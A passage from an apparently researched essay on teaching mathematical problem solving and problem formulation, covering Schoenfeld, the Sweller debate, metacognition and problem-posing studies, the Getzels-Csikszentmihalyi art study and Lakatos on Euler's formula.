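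The answers behind the second average vary a lot. In Schoenfeld's slides, one student would allow 15 to 20 minutes and another only two or three. Students may also not do what they say on a questionnaire. Still, 11.7 minutes is not long for an unfamiliar problem. The pair who succeeded after two bad choices had worked for about that long when they decided to start again.

The students had good reasons for these answers. Schoenfeld's team observed a dozen geometry classes for a year and never saw a student work on anything Schoenfeld would seriously call a problem. In one week, a class had homework assignments of 28, 45, 18, 27 and 30 exercises. A test of 25 exercises in a 54-minute period left about two minutes and ten seconds for each, almost exactly as long as the students thought a homework problem should take. One teacher advised students to know their constructions so well that they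 wouldn't "spend a lot of time thinking about them".

Schoenfeld argues that students draw conclusions about mathematics from experiences like this. They may decide that every problem has one correct method, usually the one the teacher demonstrated most recently, or that ordinary people can only memorise mathematics. They may also stop expecting mathematics to make sense. A national assessment in the United States asked how many buses an army needs to carry 1,128 soldiers if each bus holds 36. The answer is 32, because 31 buses would leave 12 soldiers behind. Schoenfeld reports that only 23% of students gave that answer, while 29% answered "31 remainder 12".

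Kurt Reusser told 97 first- and second-graders that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked them how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them worked out an answer from the numbers.

Beliefs can also stop students from using knowledge they have. Schoenfeld reports that students who think proof has nothing to do with discovery will prove a result and then make a conjecture that contradicts it. They don't expect the result they proved to be useful.

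### The classroom as a small research community

Schoenfeld tried to change these beliefs by giving students a different experience of mathematics, because he didn't think telling them they were wrong would be enough. They worked on questions for days or weeks and judged the answers themselves. He asked them what they thought was true and why, and never gave them a statement to prove. He also withheld his own solutions, even when he could have explained one in ten minutes.

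In the first week, the students made a magic square by putting the numbers 1 to 9 in a three-by-three grid so that every row, column and diagonal had the same sum. They did this easily. Schoenfeld then asked why 5 has to go in the centre, and whether a square of other whole numbers could have a sum of 87 or 88.

One argument answers both questions. Four lines pass through the centre: one row, one column and the two diagonals. Together they include every outer number once and the centre number four times. If each line adds up to S, the four lines total 4S, while the whole grid totals 3S. The difference, S, comes from counting the centre three extra times, so S is three times the centre number. With the numbers 1 to 9, S is 15 and the centre is 5. A sum of 87 requires 29 in the centre, and adding 24 to every number in the original square produces such a grid. A sum of 88 is impossible because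 88 is not divisible by 3.

Schoenfeld also refers readers to a 1998 study by Arcavi, Kessel, Meira and Smith, who analysed how a community formed in his classroom.

Later the class looked for right triangles whose sides are all whole numbers. They already knew several, such as 3, 4, 5 and 8, 15, 17, and they decided to ignore those that were multiples of others. In every example they had, the longest side was either 1 or 2 more than the next longest. They conjectured that this was always true.

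They proved that there are infinitely many triangles of each kind. For a difference of 1, the shortest side, a, can be any odd number from 3 upwards, and the other two sides are then (a² − 1)/2 and (a² + 1)/2. For example, a = 7 gives the triangle 7, 24, 25.

They also proved that the difference is never 3. One way is to call the sides a, b and b + 3. By Pythagoras' theorem, a² = (b + 3)² − b² = 6b + 9. This is divisible by 3, so a is too, and a² is divisible by 9. Then 6b must also be divisible by 9, so b is divisible by 3. All three sides are therefore multiples of 3, and the class had excluded such triangles.

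At this point a student asked whether they would have a publishable theorem if they proved the whole conjecture. They wouldn't, because the triangle 20, 21, 29 is a counterexample, and mathematicians have long had a formula for every such triangle. But the three results the class had proved were new to Schoenfeld. He argues that the students were doing real mathematics, at the limits of what their own community knew.

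This part of the course is probably the closest to research, since the students chose what to conjecture and had no answer to check against. It has also been measured the least. Schoenfeld describes several other teachers who ran classes this way, from fifth grade to university, and says these cases offer some anecdotal and some more objective evidence of success but raise far more questions than they answer.

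The method also depends on a teacher who knows when to step in. Cooney (1985) described a new teacher who said he believed in problem solving but gave it up for drill when he had too much material to cover. Schoenfeld later studied a beginner named Mark Nelson, who had the opposite problem because he believed that ideas in a lesson had to come from the students. When he asked his algebra class what was left after cancelling everything in x⁵/x⁵, they told him "zero" and "nada". He knew the answer was 1, but Schoenfeld found that Nelson's belief kept him from explaining why. Nelson got past this only when a student said "x to the zero over 1" and he misheard it as "x to the zero equals 1".

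## How well have these findings held up since the 1980s?

Much of the evidence that students can learn heuristics and control came from courses and experiments Schoenfeld ran himself. Since then, critics have argued that general strategies aren't worth teaching, and other researchers have tested related methods on many more students.

### The case against general strategies

The most direct criticism came from the educational psychologists Sweller, Clark and Kirschner (2010). In *Teaching general problem solving does not lead to mathematical skills or knowledge*, they accept that students can learn to use strategies like Pólya's, but deny that anyone has shown that this makes students better at solving problems. They write that after more than fifty years there was still no body of randomised, controlled experiments showing that it does. In the title of the original version, they also denied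 that teaching general problem solving was a "viable addition" to teaching mathematics.

Sweller and colleagues begin their own explanation of skill with chess. To find out why masters always beat weekend players, Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to reproduce it. Masters were about 70% accurate and weekend players about 30%. In 1973 Chase and Simon repeated the experiment and added random positions, on which both groups scored about 30%. So masters do better because they recognise arrangements they have met before, not because they have better memories in general. Sweller and colleagues say that a master has learned tens of thousands of these arrangements, along with the best moves for each.

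They think mathematicians do the same thing. An expert has stored a huge number of schemas, patterns that let her classify a problem by the steps that solve it. When a problem fits no schema, people use means-ends analysis, which means comparing where they are with where they want to be and looking for a step that reduces the difference. They argue that everyone does this automatically, so a teacher has nothing to add, and conclude, "There are no separate, general problem-solving strategies that can be learned."

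The chess experiments are good evidence that experts have stored a great deal of knowledge, but they can't show that experts have nothing else, because a five-second memory test doesn't measure how a player decides which moves to examine or when to stop. Schoenfeld recorded a mathematician who had fewer of the relevant facts ready than most of the students did, but who solved a problem that most of them couldn't. He is only one person, but knowing more geometry doesn't easily explain his success.

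The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Sweller and colleagues say that skill consists of many specific strategies, each relevant to particular problems. Schoenfeld had also come to think in terms of specific strategies, and one of them, trying n = 1, 2, 3, works on sums, on counting subsets and on some geometry problems. Sweller and colleagues don't say how widely a strategy must apply to count as general, so it's unclear whether this one would.

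### Why studying solutions might teach more than searching for them

Sweller objects to unaided problem solving because people can hold and use only a small amount of information in working memory at one time. In *Direct instruction and problem solving*, Treffers (2019) explains that, according to the theory, searching for a solution loads working memory so heavily that the student can't transfer anything new to long-term memory, even if she solves the problem.

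For example, suppose a beginner has to find a from the equation (a + b)/c = d. If she uses means-ends analysis, she has to remember that she wants a on its own, notice that b and c are in the way, think of operations that might remove them, and keep track of what each would do to the equation. A worked example shows her the steps:

a + b = cd

a = cd − b

Now she can concentrate on why the c has to go before the b. The next time she sees an equation of this form, she may recognise it.

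Sweller and Cooper tested this idea in 1985 in experiments on school algebra. Studying worked examples took students much less time than solving the same problems. Afterwards, the students who had studied examples also solved problems faster and made fewer mistakes, but only when the problems had the same structure as the examples. This supports the theory about schemas, but it also means the experiments don't show how to prepare anyone for a problem with a new structure.

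Many randomised experiments have since found that novices learn more from worked examples than from practice alone. *When problem solving is superior to studying worked examples*, a 2001 article Sweller co-wrote, reports that this advantage depends on the learner's experience. Someone who already has the schema gains little from reading the steps again.

A teacher can use worked examples and heuristics together, so they aren't really alternatives. In Schoenfeld's 1979 experiment and in Rott and Gawlick's version, students whose worked solutions came with notes on strategy improved more than those who had the solutions alone, so naming the strategy seems to make a worked example more effective. Sweller and colleagues don't discuss this comparison, although it is the most relevant one. They could reasonably reply that two experiments with only 26 students in total aren't yet a body of evidence.

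### How Schoenfeld and others replied

Schoenfeld answered on a mailing list for researchers in undergraduate mathematics education, and the physicist Richard Hake published extracts in *Latest Doceamus against inquiry-based learning* (Hake, 2010). In these extracts, Schoenfeld called "general problem solving" a straw man. He said that mathematics has its own problem-solving techniques and that "plenty of evidence" shows students can learn them, so he considered it nonsensical to set problem solving against mathematical knowledge.

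This is a fair description of his work, which always treated knowledge as one of the things a solver needs. But it only partly answers the criticism. Sweller and colleagues had already granted that students can learn the techniques, but they wanted randomised trials in which students who learned them went on to solve more problems. Schoenfeld had compared his students with a group taking a programming course, but hadn't assigned students to the two courses at random.

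Hake was also objecting to a 2006 article in which the same three psychologists, Sweller, Kirschner and Clark, argued that teaching with "minimal guidance" had failed. He replied that inquiry-based courses generally aren't unguided, and aren't failures. The three had responded to similar critics in 2007 by arguing that a student who has to discover a solution always gets less guidance than one who sees it. That is true, but it doesn't follow that she always learns less. When Schoenfeld asked groups what they were doing and why, he guided how they worked without giving them the solution.

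Both sides disliked ordinary mathematics lessons. *How Much Complexity Can One Theory Take?*, a commentary on Sweller's theory, quotes his 1989 complaint that teachers present new material, demonstrate one or two examples and then set a long list of exercises. Schoenfeld criticized the same routine at about the same time. Sweller proposed giving students more solutions to study, or "goal-free" problems, such as finding as many of the angles in a figure as they can. Students then don't have to keep comparing their position with a fixed goal.

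### Adding metacognitive questions to mathematics lessons

Most of the later controlled research has tested metacognition rather than Pólya's list. One of the best-known programmes is IMPROVE, which stands for introducing new concepts, metacognitive questioning, practising, reviewing and reducing difficulties, obtaining mastery, verification and enrichment. Students learn to ask themselves what a problem is about, how it differs from problems they have solved before, and which strategy suits it and why. They also work with classmates and get regular feedback, with extra help or harder work depending on how they do.

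Mevarech and Kramarski (1997) tested the IMPROVE programme on seventh-graders in two studies, one with 247 students and another that followed 265 over a full school year. In both, the IMPROVE students did significantly better on various measures of mathematics achievement than students in classes without the programme. However, the comparison students also lacked the programme's group work and feedback, so its questions may not have caused the difference.

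Kramarski's *The effects of meta-cognitive training on solving mathematical authentic tasks* comes closer to separating these effects. Ninety-one seventh-graders in three classrooms all learned in cooperative groups, but only some also received metacognitive instruction. Those students did significantly better on both standard and realistic tasks. This suggests that a teacher who copied Schoenfeld's small groups but left out his questions would lose some of the benefit. With only three classrooms, though, one unusually good teacher could have produced much of the difference.

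Mevarech and Fridkin (2006), in *The effects of IMPROVE on mathematical knowledge, mathematical reasoning and meta-cognition*, studied 81 older students on a pre-college course. They randomly divided the students into two groups, gave both the same learning materials, and taught one with IMPROVE. The IMPROVE group scored significantly higher on mathematical knowledge, mathematical reasoning and all three measures of metacognition. Because the division was random, the IMPROVE group is unlikely to have scored higher just because it started with stronger students. But each method was taught to only one group, so the groups may have differed in other ways once teaching began.

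These studies are evidence against the claim that general problem-solving instruction isn't a viable addition to mathematics teaching. The questions in IMPROVE are general, since a student could ask them about almost any problem, and adding them to ordinary content seems to have helped. The studies don't test whether such instruction can replace content, because IMPROVE students learned the content too.

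A larger study tested Solve It!, a programme that teaches a routine for word problems, which includes paraphrasing the problem, picturing it, estimating the answer and checking it. The study began with one seventh-grade teacher from each of 40 middle schools in one city, and 34 teachers remained at the end. Over eight months, 644 students who used the programme as part of the district curriculum improved faster on regular problem-solving tests than 415 students who followed the curriculum alone. This shows that teachers in ordinary schools can run such a programme successfully, although following a fixed routine takes less judgment than choosing between heuristics.

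### Five months of heuristics in two eighth-grade classes

*Heuristic literacy development and its relation to mathematical achievements of middle school students* (Koichu, Berman and Moore, 2007) stayed closer to Pólya. The study involved 37 students in two classes over five months. The teachers added heuristics to the usual algebra and geometry instead of running a separate course.

The lesson began with a game in which students were given a mouse's path through a maze and had to find where it started. Some students traced the path backwards from the cheese at its end. Others guessed a starting point, followed the path, and moved the whole path when it missed the cheese. When the teacher asked them to name these strategies, their suggestions included "from the end to the beginning" and "to guess and fix". They then played without writing anything down, which made working backwards difficult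 because they had to remember the whole path. This taught them that the best strategy can change with the conditions. Later in the lesson, they tried to recall when they had used the same strategies in mathematics.

In another lesson, many students had failed to factor

30x³ − 15x² − 14x² + 7x − 4x + 2

The teacher tried it at the board, thinking aloud. She combined similar terms to get 30x³ − 29x² + 3x + 2, saw no useful way to group them, and went back to the original. There the numbers come in pairs, 30 and 15, 14 and 7, 4 and 2. Taking out what each pair has in common gives

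15x²(2x − 1) − 7x(2x − 1) − 2(2x − 1)

and so 2x − 1 is a factor of the whole expression. An observer was sure that she hadn't known the solution in advance. When a student asked how she had known what to do, she said she had tried different things and planned one step ahead of her writing.

The teachers also paired problems that looked different. After proving a formula about a trapezoid by drawing in heights to make right triangles, students had to find the height of a triangle with sides 9, 10 and 17, measured from the side of 17. The height, h, divides the triangle into two right triangles. Students couldn't decide which one to use until somebody suggested using both. If the side of 17 splits into x and 17 − x, then

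x² + h² = 10²

(17 − x)² + h² = 9²

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 154/17, and so h = 72/17, or about 4.2.

The researchers interviewed students at the beginning, middle and end while they solved problems aloud. They also measured achievement with the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), which is an advantage because they hadn't designed it to match their lessons. By the end, average SAT scores had risen significantly and students were using more heuristics. Students whose scores improved also tended to improve in their use of heuristics. Those with weaker starting scores improved more on both measures.

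But the study had no comparison class. Five months of ordinary lessons would probably have raised the scores too, and students who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next anyway. The study therefore shows that this kind of teaching can fit into normal lessons, but not how much it helps.

It is also unclear what the researchers counted as heuristics. Rott (2015), in *Rethinking Heuristics*, showed nine definitions of "heuristic" to 18 experts on problem solving, who did not unanimously accept or reject any of them. Other researchers treat planning and self-evaluation as metacognition, but Koichu and colleagues count them as heuristics, so some of the extra "heuristics" their students used could be what Schoenfeld called control. Rott also lists several studies in which students who used more heuristics did better, but notes that such studies rarely examine how using heuristics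 improves problem solving.

A randomised experiment on a single strategy gives firmer evidence that explicit teaching can carry over to new tasks. *Explicit teaching of meta-strategic knowledge in authentic classroom situations* reports on 119 eighth-graders from six classes, with equal numbers of high and low achievers randomly assigned to each condition. The strategy was control of variables, or changing one thing at a time while holding the rest fixed. Students who were taught explicit, general knowledge about the strategy improved greatly and kept their advantage on delayed tests of transfer. However, this strategy is easier to define than most of Pólya's.

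### Why the average effects range from 0.12 to 1.36

Several recent meta-analyses of metacognitive teaching report very different average effects. *Effectiveness of the Metacognitive-based Pedagogical Intervention on Mathematics Achievement* covers 23 studies from 2015 to 2022 and reports an average effect of 1.36 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move an average student ahead of about 91% of the comparison group. Hidayat, Mohd Saad and Wewe (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of metacognitive instruction on mathematics achievement*, combined 43 studies with 13,924 students and also found an effect of at least one standard deviation.

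That is hard to believe of a change in teaching method. Eberhart, Schäfer and Bryce (2025), in *Are metacognition interventions in young children effective?*, combined 67 studies of preschool and elementary school children and found an average effect of 0.48 across all outcomes (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.61). Their average isn't directly comparable because they looked at younger children and at more than mathematics, but they also analysed which kinds of study reported large effects.

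The effect varied most with the kind of test. It averaged 0.88 on academic tests that researchers had made themselves, but only 0.12 on standardised tests. An effect of 0.12 would put an average child ahead of about 55% of the comparison group. Researchers usually write their own tests to measure what they have taught, so a child can score well by doing what the programme practised. Measuring this can be legitimate, since a general achievement test may contain hardly any unfamiliar problems. But a gain that appears mainly on the researchers' own test is weak evidence of transfer.

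The estimate of 0.12 comes largely from studies of reading and writing. In mathematics, eight studies used researcher-made tests and only two used standardised ones, which is too few to estimate how much metacognitive teaching raises young children's scores on standardised mathematics tests.

The comparison group may matter too. The average effect was 0.37 when the comparison children did some other activity and 0.60 when they did nothing special, though the difference could be due to chance. Programmes that taught children to monitor their work had a smaller average effect (0.41) than those that didn't (0.80). Only 12 studies tested programmes without monitoring, and they may have differed in other ways. Still, if monitoring were the main reason these programmes work, we would expect the opposite result.

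Researchers also disagree about how long the benefits last. Eberhart and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 at follow-up, down from 0.48. De Boer, Donker, Kostons and van der Werf examined 48 programmes that taught metacognitive strategies and found a slight increase in the effect on academic performance, from 0.50 right after the teaching to 0.63 later.

Some individual claims are even less plausible than the large averages. In January 2024 the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* published an article claiming that 82 middle school students gained the equivalent of 2.8 years on standardised tests after a four-week summer camp that taught metacognitive strategies. Loveless, in *My letter to the Editor of Notices of the AMS*, calculated the effect as 0.91 standard deviations and said it "defies belief". That effect is more than seven times the average that Eberhart and colleagues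 found on standardised tests.

### When an AI tutor does the monitoring

An AI tutor can help a student the moment she is stuck, which might teach her to monitor her work or might let her avoid doing so. Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and others with a version that gave hints instead of answers. Compared with students who had no chatbot, the first group scored 48% higher during practice and the second 127% higher. In a later exam without any help, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had no chatbot. The hint group scored about the same as those students, so the hints apparently prevented the harm, but the group's advantage in practice disappeared when the tutor was removed. Schoenfeld's questions were also outside help,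 and he judged them by whether students began asking them when he wasn't there.

### What became of Schoenfeld's programme

In the 1980s, Schoenfeld hoped that others would do the practical work of turning Pólya's strategies into teachable parts. Twenty-five years later, he reported, "That work did not get done."

He blames universities more than the idea itself. Working out lessons for dozens of strategies earns researchers little recognition as theorists and doesn't help them get promoted. It also requires a team, and universities mostly reward individual achievement. He says changing fashions in educational research may also have played a part.

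Schoenfeld and his critics agree that large, systematic trials of Pólya's strategies don't exist. Sweller and colleagues treat their absence after half a century as a telling sign that the strategies don't work. If Schoenfeld is right that researchers had little incentive to run such trials, their absence is much weaker evidence against the strategies. But it still doesn't show that the trials would have succeeded.

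Problem solving had more success in school policy. In the US, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics published standards in 1989 that emphasised problem solving and reasoning at every grade level, and the National Science Foundation then funded textbooks based on them. Schoenfeld cites estimates that these made up 20–25% of the textbooks in use by the time he was writing, but warns that the textbooks may not reflect what the original researchers thought and may even contradict it. By then, 44 states had committed to new standards that included making sense of problems and persevering with them. He expected the effect to depend on whether the new tests rewarded this or just facts and procedures. He saw much less change in university mathematics.

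Schoenfeld's interests had moved from individual strategies to classrooms where students ask questions, make conjectures and defend them. Megan Franke, one of his project advisers, told him that of the classroom factors she had studied, the time students spent explaining their ideas seemed to have the strongest effect on learning. Her remark fits his practice of making groups explain what they were doing, but it was informal.

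### How much confidence each finding deserves

The evidence is strongest where a test resembles the teaching, and it becomes much thinner for unfamiliar problems and independent work.

| Finding | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples help novices solve problems of the same kind | Many randomised experiments | Well supported |
| Mixed practice improves later scores on familiar kinds of problem | Several classroom trials | Well supported, but the size of the effect varies |
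| Metacognitive teaching raises scores on tests close to the lessons | IMPROVE and several meta-analyses | Well supported, though the largest estimates are doubtful |
| Metacognitive teaching raises scores on standardised mathematics tests | Few studies, and a small average effect across subjects in young children | Uncertain |
| Naming strategies helps more than practice and solutions alone | Schoenfeld's 1979 experiment, and Rott and Gawlick's | Promising, but based on two small experiments |
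| Students go on monitoring their own work after a course ends | Mainly Schoenfeld's videotapes | Plausible, but without a proper comparison |
| Strategies as broad as Pólya's are worth teaching alongside content | Small or uncontrolled studies | Disputed |

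## What is known about teaching people to formulate problems and define concepts?

In nearly all the research on heuristics and control, students started with a question that somebody else had written. In 2013, Schoenfeld listed this first among the limitations of his early studies. He had given people the tasks, whereas most problems outside the laboratory grow out of earlier work. He had also fixed the goals and kept the sessions short, with little social contact.

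Because of these limits, his laboratory work hardly tested problem formulation. Someone who has to fit a square inside a triangle can restate or vary the problem, but she already knows what would count as an answer and never has to decide whether the question is worth asking. Twenty minutes is also too short for a question that takes months to clarify. The part of his course where students made their own conjectures about right triangles came closer, but his evidence for it is mostly examples.

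Schoenfeld's later theory of decision making doesn't fill this gap. It covers "well practiced" activities, such as teaching, cooking and brain surgery, and explains people's choices by their resources, goals and beliefs. He models a person facing something unexpected as comparing the available options by how valuable each seems. But someone with a muddled question often has no good options to compare, and has to come up with some.

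### Brown and Walter's method on one theorem

Stephen Brown and Marion Walter described a method for inventing problems in their 1983 book *The Art of Problem Posing*. The student lists a theorem's attributes, asks "What if not?" of each one, turns the changed attribute into a question, and tries to answer it.

Pythagoras' theorem is good to practise on. The theorem is that if a right triangle has shorter sides a and b and longest side c, then a² + b² = c².

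| Attribute | What if not? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The figures on the sides are squares | Draw semicircles on the sides | The areas are πa²/8, πb²/8 and πc²/8, so the two smaller ones still add up to the largest |
| The angle between a and b is a right angle | Make it smaller or larger | a² + b² is greater than c² for a smaller angle and less than c² for a larger one |
| There are two shorter lengths | Use three | a² + b² + c² is the square of the diagonal of a box |
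| The power is 2 | Look for whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³ | There are none, for cubes or any higher power |
| The triangle is flat | Draw it on a globe | The theorem can fail |

An example for the last one is a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and the other two on the equator, a quarter of the way round the world from each other. It has three right angles and three equal sides, so the squares on any two sides add up to twice the square on the third.

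The method produces questions quickly but gives the student no way to tell which are worth her time. She could answer the question about semicircles in a minute. The question about powers is Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, and she couldn't tell from its wording how hard it is.

Listing the attributes also takes more insight than it seems to. The theorem doesn't mention flatness, so a student who lists only what it states will miss the change that leads to a new kind of geometry. And she can't start without a clear statement to work from.

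### How researchers score a posed problem

Researchers use "problem posing" for several activities. Edward Silver's 1994 review, *On Mathematical Problem Posing*, applies the term both to inventing new problems and to reformulating a given one, and notes that posing can happen before, during or after solving a problem. A student who restates a geometry problem to make it easier is posing a problem in Silver's sense, even though somebody else chose the topic and the goal.

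Silver and Jinfa Cai published a scoring scheme in 1996. They gave 509 middle school students a story about three people sharing the driving on a trip. Jerome drove 50 miles, Elliot drove twice as far as Jerome, and Arturo drove 80 miles more than Elliot. The students wrote questions that someone could answer from this information.

Silver and Cai checked whether each response was a mathematical question, whether it could be answered, and how complex it was. "How far did Elliot drive?" takes one step to answer. "How much further did Arturo drive than Jerome?" takes three, because the solver has to find Elliot's 100 miles, then Arturo's 180, and then subtract Jerome's 50 to get 130. "How fast did Arturo drive?" is a mathematical question, but the story doesn't give enough information to answer it.

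These are sensible things to check, but a problem can score well and still be pointless. For example, a student could ask for the total distance minus twice Jerome's distance. This takes several steps and has a definite answer (230 miles), but it's hard to see why anyone would want to know it.

Other researchers measure how many problems a student poses, how many different kinds there are, and how unusual they are. These measures resemble tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. Hayes's *Cognitive Processes in Creativity* (1990) cites a review by Mansfield and Busse that found essentially no evidence linking divergent thinking to creative performance in science. So a student who learns to pose more problems, or more unusual ones, hasn't necessarily become better at finding problems that matter.

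### What problem-posing lessons do for mathematics scores

The most recent meta-analyses report fairly large benefits. *Effects of Engaging in Problem-Posing Interventions on Learners' Cognitive Mathematics Outcomes* (Ran, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combined 26 studies published between 2002 and 2024 and found an average effect of 0.53 standard deviations, which would put an average student ahead of about 70% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when lessons used technology and when students had example problems to work from.

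Balacuit and Salazar (2025), in *A Meta-analysis of the Utilization of Problem-Posing Approach*, combined 16 studies and found an average effect of 0.73 on mathematics achievement, which would put an average student ahead of about 77% of the comparison group. The effect varied with grade level and subject, but they found no sign that it depended on the country or on whether researchers had sampled students randomly. This is only slightly reassuring, because 16 studies can easily miss a real difference between groups, and choosing students at random for a study isn't the same as assigning them at random to the new or old lessons.

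These averages suggest that inventing problems helps students learn mathematics. That makes sense, since a student has to think about how fractions work to write a solvable problem about them. But "achievement" and "cognitive outcomes" are much broader than skill at formulating problems, so a student could score higher on textbook problems without getting any better at formulating her own.

There are also reasons to expect the true effect to be smaller. The metacognitive programmes for young children had much larger effects on tests the researchers wrote than on standardised tests, and the same could easily happen here. Serin's *Problem posing in mathematics education* surveys 440 articles from 1984 to 2025, calls the literature fragmented, and notes that the studies often rely on limited samples or particular classroom settings.

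The benefit of example problems may have little relevance to open-ended formulation. An example shows the student what a finished problem looks like and gives her something to vary, as Pythagoras' theorem did. Someone looking for the right question in a new area may have no such example to work from.

### Art students who explored before they drew

Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi published the best-known study of people finding their own problems, which involved art students, in 1971. They contrasted presented problems, where people know the problem, the method and the right kind of answer from the start, with discovered problems, where people have to work these out. Csikszentmihalyi (2014) reprints the article with his later thoughts about it in *The Systems Model of Creativity*.

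The 31 students were all men in their third or fourth year at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. They came to a studio one at a time and found 27 objects on a table, including a bunch of grapes, a gear shift and a velvet hat. Each student arranged some of the objects on a second table and drew a still life, with no time limit.

An observer recorded how many objects each student handled before he started drawing, how unusual his choices were, and how closely he explored the objects. A student who just moved objects from one table to the other got the lowest score for exploration, while one who looked through the prism or folded the hat into different shapes scored higher. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi combined these measures into a score for problem formulation, and separately scored the students' behaviour while they drew.

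Five artists and critics then rated the drawings without knowing who had made them. The table shows the correlations between some of the behaviour scores and these ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Behaviour | Originality | Overall value | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation before drawing (total score) | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Discovery while drawing (total score) | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
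| How far the drawing departed from the arrangement | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| How late its final structure appeared | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.18 |

Students who explored more before drawing tended to produce drawings that the judges considered more original (a correlation of 0.54). The link with craftsmanship was weaker and could be due to chance. The study had only 31 students, so even the correlation with originality is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.23 to 0.75.

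The judges also disagreed a lot. Their agreement coefficient for originality was 0.31 for individual judges but 0.69 for their combined ratings. One judge equated both originality and aesthetic value with "honesty" and "naivete".

In the 1971 data, drawings that departed further from the objects on the table got higher ratings, but when a drawing's final structure appeared made almost no difference to its rating. This only partly supports Csikszentmihalyi's later recollection that some drawings were recognisable from the first strokes, others changed completely, and experts preferred the ones that changed.

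### What became of the art students

The follow-up seems to support the idea that problem finding matters for a career. According to Sawyer, in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, the researchers found 27 of the students five years after graduation. Those who had explored more in the studio had been far more successful as artists. Of the 11 who had explored least, eight had left art altogether. (Sawyer also says that the students had only an hour to draw, but the 1971 article reports that there was no limit.)

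The results after 18 years were less clear. Csikszentmihalyi found that some of the most promising students were working in real estate or remodelling old houses, and one was a successful plumbing contractor. Women in the wider study had scored higher than the men on creativity tests and received better ratings from their teachers. By then, none of these women was known professionally, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. He concluded that studying individuals alone could not explain creative success, because other people decide which work to exhibit, publish or ignore.

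Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi warned against inferring that touching many objects causes originality. A student who is already imaginative may see more possibilities in a velvet hat and so spend longer playing with it. They also left open whether the result applies to mathematics or science. *Problem finding in art*, a page from HKU, an arts university in Utrecht, mentions a 1985 study by Moore that replicated the result with middle-school writers, but writing a story is quite different from defining a concept.

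The study's main weakness as evidence about teaching is that nobody taught the students to explore. To test teaching properly, researchers would have needed to encourage a randomly chosen group to spend longer on the objects, then compare their drawings with everyone else's. Sawyer reports from his own interviews that the best art and design professors do teach this way of working. That suggests the skill might be teachable, but the interviews don't measure what the students learned.

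### Is finding a problem different from solving one?

Herbert Simon thought that creative work used the same processes as everyday problem solving. As Hayes explains this view, creative people usually work on ill-defined problems, which people can solve only by adding information or making decisions of their own. An architect's client, for example, specifies a few features of a building and leaves the rest to the architect.

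Simon and his colleagues tried to show that ordinary heuristics are enough for scientific discovery by putting them into computer programs. One program, BACON.1, looked for quantities that stayed constant. If two quantities increased together, it computed their ratio. If one increased while the other decreased, it computed their product.

These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit once, P. In the table, D is in multiples of the Earth's distance and P is in years.

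| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P increase together, so under the rules, the ratio to try is D/P. D/P decreases as D increases, so the next thing to try is their product, D²/P. D²/P increases as D/P decreases, and multiplying these two gives D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

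Csikszentmihalyi objected that Simon had turned a discovered problem into a presented one. The program received the right information and a method for using it, whereas the original scientists had to decide what information they needed. In the table, three short steps lead from D and P to the law, but somebody first had to suspect that distance and time were the quantities to compare, and to leave out things like the planets' brightness. Hayes partly concedes this, saying it would still be interesting to ask what led a person to examine the data.

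But the line between the two kinds of problem may be less sharp than Csikszentmihalyi suggests. Hayes also describes AM, a 1976 program by Douglas Lenat that used heuristics to look for interesting ideas in mathematics. It arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. So heuristics can sometimes lead to new questions as well as solutions.

This disagreement matters for teaching because, if Simon was right, a course in heuristics might help with formulation as long as students practise on ill-defined problems. If formulation is a separate ability, students could become much better at solving set problems without improving at formulation. The programs can't settle this, because they don't show how people learn.

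### How counterexamples change the meaning of "polyhedron"

Improving a definition is a different task from inventing a problem, and Imre Lakatos wrote the classic account of it. His *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) is about Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. According to class notes from the College of the Holy Cross, Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* is a dialogue between a teacher and students in an imaginary classroom, and Lakatos doesn't treat a proof as a guarantee of absolute certainty.

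The teacher begins with a proof. If the surface of the solid were made of rubber, we could cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. This removes only a face, so V − E + F should now be 1. We then draw diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle, which leaves the total unchanged because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. Next we remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. This also leaves the total unchanged, because each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. At the end a single triangle remains, for which V − E + F = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

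A student then proposes a counterexample, a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another student replies that this isn't a real polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and the hollow cube has two separate surfaces. Lakatos calls this move **monster-barring**, since it saves the theorem by defining "polyhedron" to exclude the counterexample.

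Redefining "polyhedron" to exclude counterexamples doesn't work for long. Euler's formula says that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. Two tetrahedra joined along one edge have 6 corners, 11 edges and 8 faces, which gives 3. A picture frame made of four bars has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces if the joints count as edges, which gives 0. The students could add a clause to the definition for each new counterexample, but then "polyhedron" would just mean "solid that obeys Euler's formula".

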